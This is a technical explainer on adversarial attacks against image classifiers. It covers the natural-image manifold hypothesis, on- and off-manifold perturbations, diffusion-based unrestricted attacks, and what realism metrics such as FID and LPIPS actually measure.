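# Natural-image manifold constraints in adversarial attacks, and what realism metrics such as FID and LPIPS measure

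## Adversarial images, the natural-image manifold, and three meanings of "realistic"

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a computer-vision model misclassifies it while people still give it the original label. In a typical case from the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the classifier VGG-19 recognises a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. An attack then changes each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. The picture looks the same to a person, but VGG-19 misclassifies it.

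When such changes are visible, they tend to look like multicoloured noise. Another family of attacks is designed to avoid the noise by keeping the altered image among the images that resemble natural photographs. Papers on these attacks often cite numerical scores as evidence that the result looks real. Two common scores are LPIPS, which measures the distance between neural-network features of an altered image and those of its original, and FID, which compares the features of one set of images with those of another. How much either score supports that claim depends on which of at least three meanings of "realistic" is intended.

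### Attacks and pixel budgets

The victim model is the model an attack tries to fool. The attack success rate is the share of attempted images that the victim model misclassifies after they are altered. Papers differ in what they count as an attempt. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) counts only images that the model classified correctly before alteration, so the model's ordinary mistakes don't count toward the success rate.

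If there were no limit on the alteration, an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat and count that as a success. Attacks are usually limited by a pixel budget, which caps how far the pixel values may move. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows all of them to change at once, each by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range. This is fairly strict. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses it as the smallest of three budgets, below 16/255 and 32/255.

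An L2 budget instead caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares. The two norms can rank the same pair of edits in opposite order. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, moving every value in the example image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.2. Turning one black pixel white gives an L2 length of only 1.7, but the change is about 32 times the L-infinity budget.

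Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search within a budget. It uses a loss, a number that grows as the victim model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range (the "projection"), and repeats. With steps of 2/255, four steps in the same direction take a value to the edge of an 8/255 budget. The procedure does not take into account what photographs look like. The direction is set separately for each pixel value, so neighbouring values can easily move in opposite directions, and the result resembles speckle.

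Unrestricted attacks have no pixel budget and rely instead on the edit looking natural, so they need some criterion for which images count as natural.

### The manifold hypothesis

The 150,528 numbers in the example image can take 256 values each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Almost all of them look like television static. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat a standard textbook's argument that pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture, but that any photograph has many similar ones near it, which can be reached by small changes in brightness or contrast. *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020) adds the example of a film of a dog walking in a park. Two neighbouring frames have similar pixel values, but most arrays at the same distance from the first frame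 do not look like real images.

The manifold hypothesis holds that natural photographs lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional set within the space of all pixel arrays, called the natural-image manifold. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) gives the example of a camera photographing one car from successive angles around a circle. Each picture contains 110,592 numbers, but the angle alone identifies it, so the photographs trace a closed loop through a space of 110,592 dimensions. Because the manifold is curved, a straight line between two points on it generally leaves it. The midpoint of such a line is the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs, which looks like a double exposure.

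Pope and colleagues used the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours to estimate that between 26 and 43 numbers would describe a natural photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. This estimate is uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on pictures of a sculpted face, which are commonly believed to vary in only three respects (two for the camera's position, one for the light), and got estimates from 3.5 to 25.7. For handwritten images of the digit 1, the estimates ranged from about 8 to 85. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the kind of estimate Pope and colleagues used severely understates the dimension. Despite this disagreement, the estimates stay far below the number of pixels.

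Parts of the manifold hypothesis remain unsettled. Brown, Caterini and Ross (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image collections fit a set of separate manifolds of different dimensions better than one connected manifold. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges that real images lie near such a set, not exactly on it, and calls low dimension "an empirical and conjectural premise".

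### Tangent directions, normal directions and decoders

Small steps along a manifold's surface follow tangent directions, and steps at right angles to it follow normal directions. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, work with image families for which both are known. One family shows a simple shape, such as a heart, on a 64 by 64 grid, and the shape can move sideways, move vertically, grow and rotate. That gives four tangent directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions and leaves 4,092 normal ones. Sliding the heart to the right is an on-manifold change, while brightening scattered background pixels, even faintly, is off-manifold.

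The same count for photographs suggests why an attack limited only by a pixel budget might drift off the manifold. On Pope and colleagues' highest estimate, a photograph has 43 tangent directions and 150,485 normal ones, so a random direction would have, on average, about 0.03% of its squared length along the manifold. Attacks don't choose directions at random, so the count doesn't prove that any particular attack leaves the manifold.

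Nobody can write down the tangent directions for real photographs, so attackers use a generative model to approximate the manifold. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a latent code into an image. The attack encodes a photograph, shifts the latent code slightly, decodes the result and tests whether the victim model now errs. Stutz and colleagues used almost the same optimisation as the pixel attack, maximising the loss subject to a cap on how far each number may move. Because these numbers are in the latent code, a small shift might thicken a pen stroke, whereas the pixel attack would add speckle.

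The decoder only approximates the manifold. It learned from a finite set of images, and it can produce pictures that no camera would take and fail to reproduce real photographs. Stutz and colleagues say that some of their own decoded letters are, strictly speaking, off the true manifold. When a paper calls an attack "on-manifold", readers can usually check only that a particular decoder produced the image.

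Keeping an adversarial image on the manifold also does not guarantee that the change is small or that the true label stays the same. A path through images of handwritten digits can lead from a 5 to a realistic 6. Classifying that image as a 6 is correct, so the attack has failed. To guard against such label changes, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class.

### Three questions behind one word

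Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, observes that no widely accepted formal notion of realism exists. Theis proposes defining realism as typicality, so that an image is realistic if it is a plausible sample from some distribution. A scanned digit is then realistic as a scanned digit but unrealistic as a natural photograph. Papers on adversarial images also use "realistic" to mean that an image is close to the original or that it goes unnoticed. These three meanings require different kinds of measurement.

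| Question | Tool | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Is the edit close to its original? | Full-reference metric, such as LPIPS | One altered image with its own original |
| Is it typical of photographs? | No-reference metric, such as NIQE, for one image; distributional metric, such as FID, for a set | An image, or a set of images, with the statistics of other images |
| Would a viewer notice it? | Human study | People's answers under stated viewing conditions |

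The literature often conflates these three meanings of "realistic". Guo and colleagues list FID beside LPIPS as a measure of imperceptibility and read a lower FID as greater perceptual similarity. But FID doesn't compare each altered image with its original. An "attack" that replaced every photograph with an unrelated one from the same source could score very well on FID, even though no viewer would call the replacements similar to the originals. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) is more careful. It reports nine scores across the three kinds of metric because individual scores can disagree on adversarial images.

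Human studies also need care, because the chance of noticing an edit depends on the set-up. Edits are easier to spot when the viewer can compare the altered image with the original. Theis points out that raters usually see a stream of images and can learn to recognize a method's typical patterns, whereas a no-reference metric gives an image the same score regardless of how many it has already processed.

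*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) gives an exact link between typicality and detection for viewers who see single images without their originals. An ideal observer deciding whether an image is real or the output of an algorithm succeeds with probability ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of images. TV runs from 0, when the distributions coincide and the observer can only guess, to 1, when they do not overlap. Human viewers are not ideal observers, and FID is not the total variation distance, so a low FID does not guarantee that detection will be close to chance.

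### Three edits that separate the answers

A photograph shifted sideways by two pixels is as typical as the original, since a camera aimed slightly to one side would have taken it. Yet the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two can be large, because a pixel's value may change by most of its range where a dark edge meets a light background. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people notice such shifts. Thirty participants compared pairs of 256 by 256 crops side by side, knowing that one might be shifted. They judged the pair to be the same in 56% of responses when the shift was two pixels, 80.7% when it was one, and 93.3% when there was none.

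Ghildyal and Liu then checked whether metrics were as tolerant. They took two distorted versions of an image, recorded which one a metric rated closer to the original, shifted both by two pixels and measured again. Plain L2 distance changed its ranking in 7.6% of cases, and LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network, did so in 3.4%. On smaller, 64-by-64-pixel images, where two pixels are a larger share of the width, the figures rose to 23.1% and 8.9%.

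Faint speckle noise gives almost the reverse pattern. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) added noise to ImageNet photographs under an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about two and a half steps out of 255. They used projected gradient descent to choose noise that moved each image's features, in the network FID relies on, as far as possible from their original values. The researchers describe the altered pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but the FID between the two sets was 7,929, where identical sets score 0. They also used the method in reverse to produce images that look like pure noise but have an FID of 1.05 to ImageNet. A distributional metric can therefore be badly wrong about typicality in both directions when someone optimises against it, and adversarial attacks involve optimising against a neural network.

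Suppose that an attack repaints a white wall pale green. If the wall fills 40% of a 224 by 224 picture and each of its values moves by 40 steps, the edit exceeds an 8/255 budget fivefold and has an L2 length of about 38, three times the maximum under that budget. The picture remains typical, since plenty of walls are pale green. A viewer would spot the change at once by comparing the two versions, but would have no reason to suspect it from the altered version alone. Real attacks such as ColorFool work similarly, recolouring regions within ranges chosen to be natural for each kind of object. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) nevertheless calls colour-shifting attacks, including ColorFool, unrealistic and easy for people to notice. The paper promotes a rival method, but its criticism is a fair warning that a colour can fall inside a natural range and still look wrong in its scene.

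### Fidelity against typicality in image restoration

A theorem in image restoration shows that closeness and typicality can conflict. Image restoration tries to recover an original picture from a noisy, blurred or low-resolution version. Usually many originals could have produced the same degraded picture. The guess with the lowest average squared error is their probability-weighted average, which is blurry. An algorithm that picks one plausible candidate produces a sharp picture, but that picture is further from the original on average.

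Blau and Michaeli proved that this trade-off holds for any full-reference distortion measure, not just squared error. Let D be the average distortion a restoration method is allowed, and let P(D) be the smallest achievable gap between the distribution of its outputs and that of natural images. As D shrinks, P(D) can only stay level or grow. For most measures of the gap, the curve is also convex, so near the lowest possible distortion, a small further reduction in distortion widens the gap a lot. Measuring distortion as a distance between neural-network features may weaken the trade-off but does not remove it.

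A method can match the distribution of natural images exactly with no more than twice the minimum squared error. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) quotes a later result that gives the exact tradeoff when a Wasserstein distance measures the gap between the distributions of outputs and natural images. If a method reduces this distance by some amount relative to the minimum-error method, its squared error rises by the square of that amount.

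The theorem applies only when the original image is lost. An attacker has the original and could leave it unchanged, with zero distortion and perfect typicality, so the theorem does not limit adversarial images. Any conflict between low distortion and typicality in an attack comes from the need to change the victim model's answer.

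## Digits, clothing and faces: an experiment that measured how far attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues measured how far attacks on small pictures of letters, digits, clothing and faces drift off the natural-image manifold, a question that counting dimensions can't settle. They knew the manifold exactly for the letters because they had built it. They also ran attacks confined to the manifold and used the resulting images for comparison.

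### One manifold known, three approximated

The letter collection, FONTS, uses the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. The researchers randomly shifted, slanted, resized and rotated each letter 112 times, producing 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Once the letter and typeface are fixed, six numbers determine all 784 pixel values: two for position, two for slant, one for size and one for rotation. The formula that draws the image from these numbers works as a perfect decoder, and it is differentiable, so one can calculate how every pixel responds to a small change in any of the six.

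No such formula exists for the other three collections: EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and CelebA (celebrities' faces, which the classifiers sorted into male and female). For these, Stutz and colleagues trained a VAE-GAN for each class, a generative model with an encoder, a decoder and a discriminator. Training penalises the encoder and decoder for pixel-by-pixel differences between input and output, and for codes that stray from a standard bell curve. The discriminator learns to tell decoded images from real ones, and the decoder's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes a decoded image for a real one. The resulting digits have sharp edges, though some random samples are malformed. The team also trained VAE-GANs on FONTS to compare a learned manifold with the true one.

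### The two searches

Let x be an image with label y, f the classifier and L its loss. The ordinary attack looks for a change δ in pixel values:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

The on-manifold attack first encodes x as a latent code z, then looks for a change ζ in the code:

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η,

where dec is the decoder. The main experiments measure both changes with the L-infinity norm. A version with the L2 norm sets ε at 1.5 and η at 0.3. It starts from a small random change and stops when the classifier's label changes, or after 40 steps.

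The two caps are in different units. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, ε limits changes in brightness, while η limits changes in properties such as slant or thickness. A small ζ can therefore change the pixels a lot.

### Where the altered images landed

For each ordinary adversarial image on FONTS, the researchers searched for the latent code whose decoded image was closest to it. The distance between the two images is the adversarial image's distance from the manifold. The decoded image was usually very close to the original, unattacked image.

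That result also implies the direction in which the images moved. The shortest line from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle, because otherwise moving the line's endpoint slightly along the surface would shorten it. So if the closest point on the manifold to an altered image is its own original, the image has moved at a right angle to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues describe the direction as often nearly orthogonal. A different attack, by Carlini and Wagner, also left the manifold.

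Without a perfect decoder, the team had to approximate the manifold. They treated the 50 real images nearest to each adversarial image as spanning a flat patch, calculated how much of the change δ the patch could reproduce, and used the length of the remainder as the distance from the manifold. They plotted these distances on a scale from 0 to 1.2, where turning one black pixel white counts as 1. Ordinary adversarial images were clearly farther from the manifold than unaltered test images or on-manifold adversarial ones. Where the VAE-GAN fitted the data well, the on-manifold adversarial images were hardly distinguishable from test images.

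This approximation is crude. A flat patch can't follow a curved manifold, and 50 images span at most 50 of the 784 dimensions, so even random noise would have about 94% of its squared length outside the patch. A large distance would therefore mean little on its own. The evidence comes from the comparison with the other two groups, and from FONTS, which needed no approximation. The pattern also held when the team centred the patch on the average of the 50 images instead of on the original, which is a fairer test because a patch centred on the original puts that image at distance zero by construction.

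The measurement is no use for catching attacks in practice, because it requires the original image as well as the altered one.

### Why the gradient points away from the manifold

Some of this follows from dimension alone, as the count for photographs suggested. If the manifold around a digit has 10 dimensions, we can choose 784 perpendicular axes at that point so that 10 of them run along the manifold. A random change is equally likely to point in any direction, so each axis accounts on average for 1/784 of its squared length, and the 10 manifold axes together account for 10/784, or about 1.3%. The other 98.7% is perpendicular to the manifold, and the typical angle between such a change and the manifold is about 84 degrees.

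The ratio of dimensions could not replace the measurement, however, because an attack follows the gradient of the loss, which can point in any direction. If a classifier ignored every off-manifold change, its gradient would lie wholly along the manifold despite the 98.7%. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack in practice. When Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on randomly altered images, this did not defend them effectively against attacks.

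The paper offers a reason why the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on natural images, including those near x, so a small step along the manifold barely changes the loss. The gradient's component in any direction is the rate at which the loss changes in that direction, so its components along the manifold are close to zero.

This is an idealisation, because if the loss were exactly constant along the manifold, on-manifold adversarial images could not exist, and the same paper reports many of them. Adam, the optimiser in these attacks, also rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its steps would not be exactly perpendicular to the manifold even if the gradient were.

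*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasizes codimension, the number of directions perpendicular to the manifold, which is 774 in the digit example. Training images lie on or near the manifold, so they provide a classifier with almost no information about those directions. Its decision boundary can separate the classes well along the manifold and still pass very close to it.

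Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how widely the images that a classifier assigns to a class spread through the space of possible images. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. For each class, they started from random noise and changed it until the classifier's confidence in that class passed 90%. They measured the spread of the resulting images with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal axes. If the images vary equally along 10 axes and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 10. The ratio was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the images that an ordinary classifier assigned to that class. For a standard ImageNet classifier, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

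For any continuous classifier, the set of images above 90% confidence strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%. The starting noise also spreads over every dimension, so a search that barely has to move will return a ratio near the maximum. The ratio is evidence that images the classifier confidently calls a cat lie close to almost any starting point. In a simplified model that replaces the class region with an ellipsoid, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072, compared with 512 between two random points.

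They then compared 18 classifiers. Those that resisted attacks better had lower ratios, although nobody had trained them to lower the ratio. Even the most resistant had a ratio of about 250. The correlation doesn't establish that lowering the ratio would make a classifier robust, because adversarial training could be changing both.

### Speckle and strokes

The direction of a change determines how it looks. An off-manifold change creates a combination of pixel values that, by definition, the process behind the pictures doesn't produce. For example, varying the typeface, slant or rotation of a letter doesn't put faint grey dots in its background, and no garment or camera puts the same speckle on a photograph of a shirt. A viewer who notices the change will see a texture laid over the picture. An on-manifold change alters properties that vary among real examples. It might thicken the strokes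 of a digit or remove the collar from a shirt, which would still look like a shirt.

On FONTS, the on-manifold changes reflected the shifts, slants and rotations that had generated the letters, while the ordinary changes looked like random noise. But Stutz and colleagues say that both kinds of altered image are perceptually close to the original, and that the clearest way to tell them apart is to subtract the original and look at the difference. On Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, the decoder introduced defects of its own, so the "on-manifold" images visibly departed from real ones. These defects come from approximating the manifold, not from the search for an error.

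As with the shifted photograph, an edit that looks natural can be a large pixel change. If a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, moves sideways by one pixel on a black background, 20 pixels turn white and 20 turn black. The L2 length of the change is √40, or about 6.3. The ordinary L2 attack had a cap of 1.5, which would allow the stroke to move by less than a quarter of a pixel. An L-infinity budget below 1 would also rule out the full shift.

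Larger movements can also change an image's true label, so each class had its own decoder. To test a shared decoder, Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN on all the digits and lowered the cap on latent changes to 0.1. Some altered images still became a different digit.

### Harder to find, and closer to an ordinary mistake

The classifiers resisted the on-manifold attack better than the pixel attack. In Stutz and colleagues' plots of the L2 experiments, the axes for the on-manifold attack's success rate end near 3% for EMNIST, 10% for Fashion-MNIST and 40% for FONTS, while those for the pixel attack run to 100%. These are axis ranges for plots that cover classifiers trained in several ways, so they show the results only roughly.

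The gap depends on the search method. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, the on-manifold scales run from about 50% to 70%. This attack uses the classifier's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. It searches for a change that raises the score of some wrong class above that of the right one, with a penalty on the length of the change. Raw scores give a more useful gradient when the loss is already near zero. The penalty also sets no hard limit on how far the latent code may move, which probably accounts for some of the difference. On-manifold adversarial images are therefore rare only under a particular attack and cap.

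*When adversarial examples are excusable* reports a similar gap. Confining the attack to the manifold cut adversarial errors by 90%. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true class boundary and resembled the mistakes classifiers make on difficult test images.

That resemblance matches the other main finding of Stutz and colleagues. They trained classifiers on different numbers of images, which gave them different error rates on new images (test error). The on-manifold attack succeeded more often against classifiers with higher test error, and in the L2 experiments on letters and digits the relationship was close to a straight line. The pixel attack's success rate hardly varied with test error. For one simple type of network, it stayed near 100% except where the network had trained on pixel-attack images. Both patterns also appeared in larger networks.

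An on-manifold adversarial image could have turned up in the test set, so a classifier that gets it wrong is making a generalisation error, the same kind of mistake it makes on any new image. The attack only searches for such errors. More training data, or training on on-manifold adversarial images, reduces them. However, on-manifold training did little to protect against the pixel attack. It also stopped helping when a single decoder was used for all classes, because some of the training images then had the wrong label.

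### Adversarial spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea that adversarial examples exist because they leave the manifold. Their experiment, usually called "adversarial spheres", uses no images. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point belongs to.

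A network trained on 50 million points made no errors when tested on 20 million others. An attack still found errors, even though it rescaled the altered point after every step to keep it on its sphere. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

A theorem explains how such rare errors can be so close. Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. Those errors would be furthest from the other points, on average, if they formed a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. For any classifier, however it was trained, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy,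 n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With 99% accuracy and 500 dimensions, the bound is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600,000.

The result refutes the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold. It is consistent with Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples both on and off it. They linked on-manifold errors to test error, and this result shows that such errors can lie near most points even when test error is too low to measure.

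The spheres may not closely resemble photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, so a random change has 99.8% of its squared length along the surface, compared with 1.3% for the digits. The effect also depends on high dimension. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors below 100 dimensions, although some may exist, and most estimates of the dimension of the natural-photograph manifold are well below 100.

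Gilmer and colleagues checked their bound against MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay 6.59 away on average. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Given the geometry of the digits, a classifier could therefore have similar accuracy and far more distant errors, so much of the vulnerability must come from the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and says the bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

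### Does the noise carry information?

Another objection is to the word "artefact". *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who showed that classifiers can learn from adversarial perturbations as features. On that view, an altered image is a reasonable input, and treating it as outside the data misses why the attack works.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2025) helps to reconcile the two positions by showing that data sets such as CIFAR-10 contain directions in which images vary very little, but which still help an ordinary classifier to predict the label. A robust classifier can't use them, because a small change to the image would swamp the signal. An attack could push an image along such a direction much further than any real image goes, which would take it off the manifold even though the direction is informative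 about the label. Whether most adversarial noise is of this sort remains open. The distances that Stutz and colleagues measured can't settle the question, because a flat patch drawn through 50 images would miss such faint directions.

The pictures in their study were also small and simple. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared image collections and network designs across a wide range of input sizes and found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input values grows. The pixel attack's success is therefore probably not limited to small images. The paper leaves open whether geometry or network design is responsible. The on-manifold half of the original study is harder to extend to full-size photographs, because a VAE-GAN reproduces them much less faithfully than it does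 digits. Later attacks use diffusion models to approximate the manifold better.

### When a pixel attack stops producing noise

Whether searching in pixel space produces speckle depends partly on the victim model. Researchers had noticed that the gradients of robust classifiers, those trained to resist small changes, look quite different from the gradients of ordinary ones. Displayed as pictures, the robust classifiers' gradients show recognisable parts of the object, and following them repeatedly towards one class produces a crude picture of that class. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients.

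In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain these gradients in terms of the manifold. For a very small noise vector u, the classifier's output changes by approximately ∇f · u, where ∇f is the output's gradient. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise gives an average of σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The ratio of the second average to the first is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. A classifier is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

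Robust training does not explicitly distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold directions, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the training data leads it to suppress responses to off-manifold changes more. The classifier must respond to on-manifold changes to tell the classes apart, so suppressing those responses reduces accuracy. It can suppress responses to off-manifold changes without losing accuracy, because no training image lies off the manifold.

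Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. The researchers used an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together, to estimate the manifold's directions, then added noise of a fixed size along the manifold or away from it. Ordinary classifiers were more sensitive to the off-manifold noise. Stronger robust training reduced that sensitivity but left sensitivity to on-manifold noise about the same. Even stronger training reduced on-manifold sensitivity too, and accuracy fell steeply.

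The team compared the gradients with the output of a diffusion model, which indicates how to change an image to make it more typical of its class. Their visual similarity followed the same course, peaking at intermediate levels of robust training and then declining. The team measured it with LPIPS, a metric fitted to people's judgements of ordinary images, not gradients, so the exact values are less reliable than the rise and fall. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must favour off-manifold directions.

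Salvatore and colleagues found something similar when they started from random noise and changed it to raise a classifier's confidence. With ordinary classifiers, the result still looked like noise. With the most robust one, a few classes gave recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and these classes had the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140. The search was the same for all the classifiers and had no manifold constraint. When an attack paper shows natural-looking changes, a robust victim model may therefore be part of the reason, and a fair comparison between attacks has to use the same victim model.

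## Diffusion-based attacks: how a generative model keeps an edit plausible, and where it fails

Most recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which are networks trained to remove noise from pictures. This training gives them a usable approximation of the natural-image manifold, and it is also why attacks built on them rarely leave speckle.

### Noise, denoising and the score

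Each training step takes a photograph x and adds random noise. If n is noise with variance 1 in every pixel value and σ is the noise level, the network receives

y = x + σn

and has to predict n. The noise levels range from faint grain to pictures in which nothing of the original is visible.

To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels. A deterministic sampler can also run backwards, from a given photograph to the starting noise from which the model would regenerate it. This is called inversion, and the starting noise serves as the photograph's latent code. Stable Diffusion does all this on compressed images. Its encoder turns a 512 by 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) into 16,384 numbers, noise is added and removed in this compressed form, and a decoder converts the result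 back to pixels.

Let p_σ(y) be the probability density of noisy images at noise level σ. The score, ∇log p_σ(y), points in the direction in which a small change to y raises the log-density fastest. The noise is essential because an infinitely thin manifold has zero density almost everywhere, which would leave no slope to follow. Adding noise spreads the density through the whole space. At low noise levels, the score at an image slightly off the manifold points back to the nearest part of it, roughly at a right angle to the manifold. An attacker can therefore use the model to find which way the manifold lies, although the model does not provide a list of tangent directions.

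### Why denoising removes speckle and keeps colour

Tweedie's formula links the score to denoising:

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y)

The left side is the average of all the originals that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y. One step from y along the score reaches this average. A network that predicts the noise with the smallest possible squared error has therefore also learned the score, because its prediction is −σ∇log p_σ(y).

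Suppose natural images follow a Gaussian distribution, with variance λ along the direction of an edit. If the added Gaussian noise has variance σ², averaging over the plausible originals keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the edit. Let σ² be 1. Photographs of rooms differ a lot in wall colour, so that direction might have a variance of 100, and denoising keeps 99% of a colour change. Photographs hardly differ along any particular pattern of faint speckle. If that variance is 0.01, denoising keeps 1% of the speckle. Real images aren't Gaussian, but for any distribution of images, the average's response to a small change in the noisy image y is the covariance of the plausible originals divided by σ². Changes therefore survive along directions in which those originals differ from each other.

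DiffPure, a defence, uses this by adding noise to images and then removing it before they reach a classifier. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, tested it against attacks built on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the victim. After cleaning, 26.8% of the images from a pixel attack called DIM still fooled the victim, compared with 84.1% of those from NCF, which changes colours. TIM, a pixel attack that smooths its noise, fell in between at 54.3%, perhaps because coarser noise looks more like ordinary shading. These rates include mistakes caused by the cleaning itself. In a different set-up, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, found that DiffPure raised a classifier's error rate on unaltered photographs from 6.8% to 15.4%.

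### Searching from the photograph's own latent code

Chen, Li and colleagues built their Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) on Stable Diffusion. A captioning model describes the photograph, inversion finds its starting noise z, and a further optimisation adjusts the sampler until it reproduces the photograph closely. The attack then looks for a small change δ to the starting noise. With G for the whole denoising process and f for the surrogate, the objective is to

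maximise L(f(G(z + δ)), y) − β · MSE(G(z + δ), x), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ and G(z + δ) being natural.

Here L is the classification loss for the true label y, MSE is the average squared difference from the original x, and β and κ are constants. The objective does not test the last condition. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on millions of natural images guarantees photorealism by itself, and assume that a small enough δ keeps the content consistent.

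Inversion seems fairly harmless. Photographs that the team only inverted and regenerated fooled ten classifiers 7.4% of the time on average, compared with 6.8% for the originals. The search is more likely to leave the image manifold. Computing a gradient back through every denoising step takes too much memory, so ACA treats the whole process as multiplication by a constant. A gradient that passed back through the denoiser would lose most of its off-manifold part, for the same reason that speckle disappears, and Wang and colleagues derive a theorem to this effect under some assumptions. ACA instead searches along an ordinary classifier gradient, which keeps that part, and only the denoising that follows draws the result back towards plausible images.

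DiffAttack (2024) inverts the photograph only part of the way, so the latent code still contains the layout. It then spreads out the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, which link regions of the picture to words of the prompt. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as distracting the model's attention. The hope is that an edit that hides the object from the diffusion model will also hide it from classifiers the attacker has never tested. DiffAttack also uses a penalty to keep the self-attention maps, which represent how strongly each region relates to every other, close to the original's. The composition should therefore stay the same while surfaces and small details change.

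*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes APA, a later attack that handles fidelity and deception in separate stages. The first stage fine-tunes the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph, with a similarity score as the reward. The second changes the latent code or the prompt in response to the surrogate's output.

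### Steering the sampler

Other attacks change the image during generation. At every denoising step, the sampler estimates the finished image as the average in Tweedie's formula. In *AdvDiffuser* (2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues alter these estimates to steer the latent code, whether they generate the image from scratch or with a reference photograph. The remaining steps denoise the alteration along with the rest of the image, which should remove whatever doesn't fit. The researchers chose a diffusion model because they think attacks that perturb the latent codes of GANs and VAEs lose high-level information and so look unnatural.

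*AdvDiff* (2024) criticises another shortcut, inserting projected-gradient steps directly into a generator's sampling, because this tends to produce unrealistic pictures. It instead adds guidance from the classifier to the denoising process.

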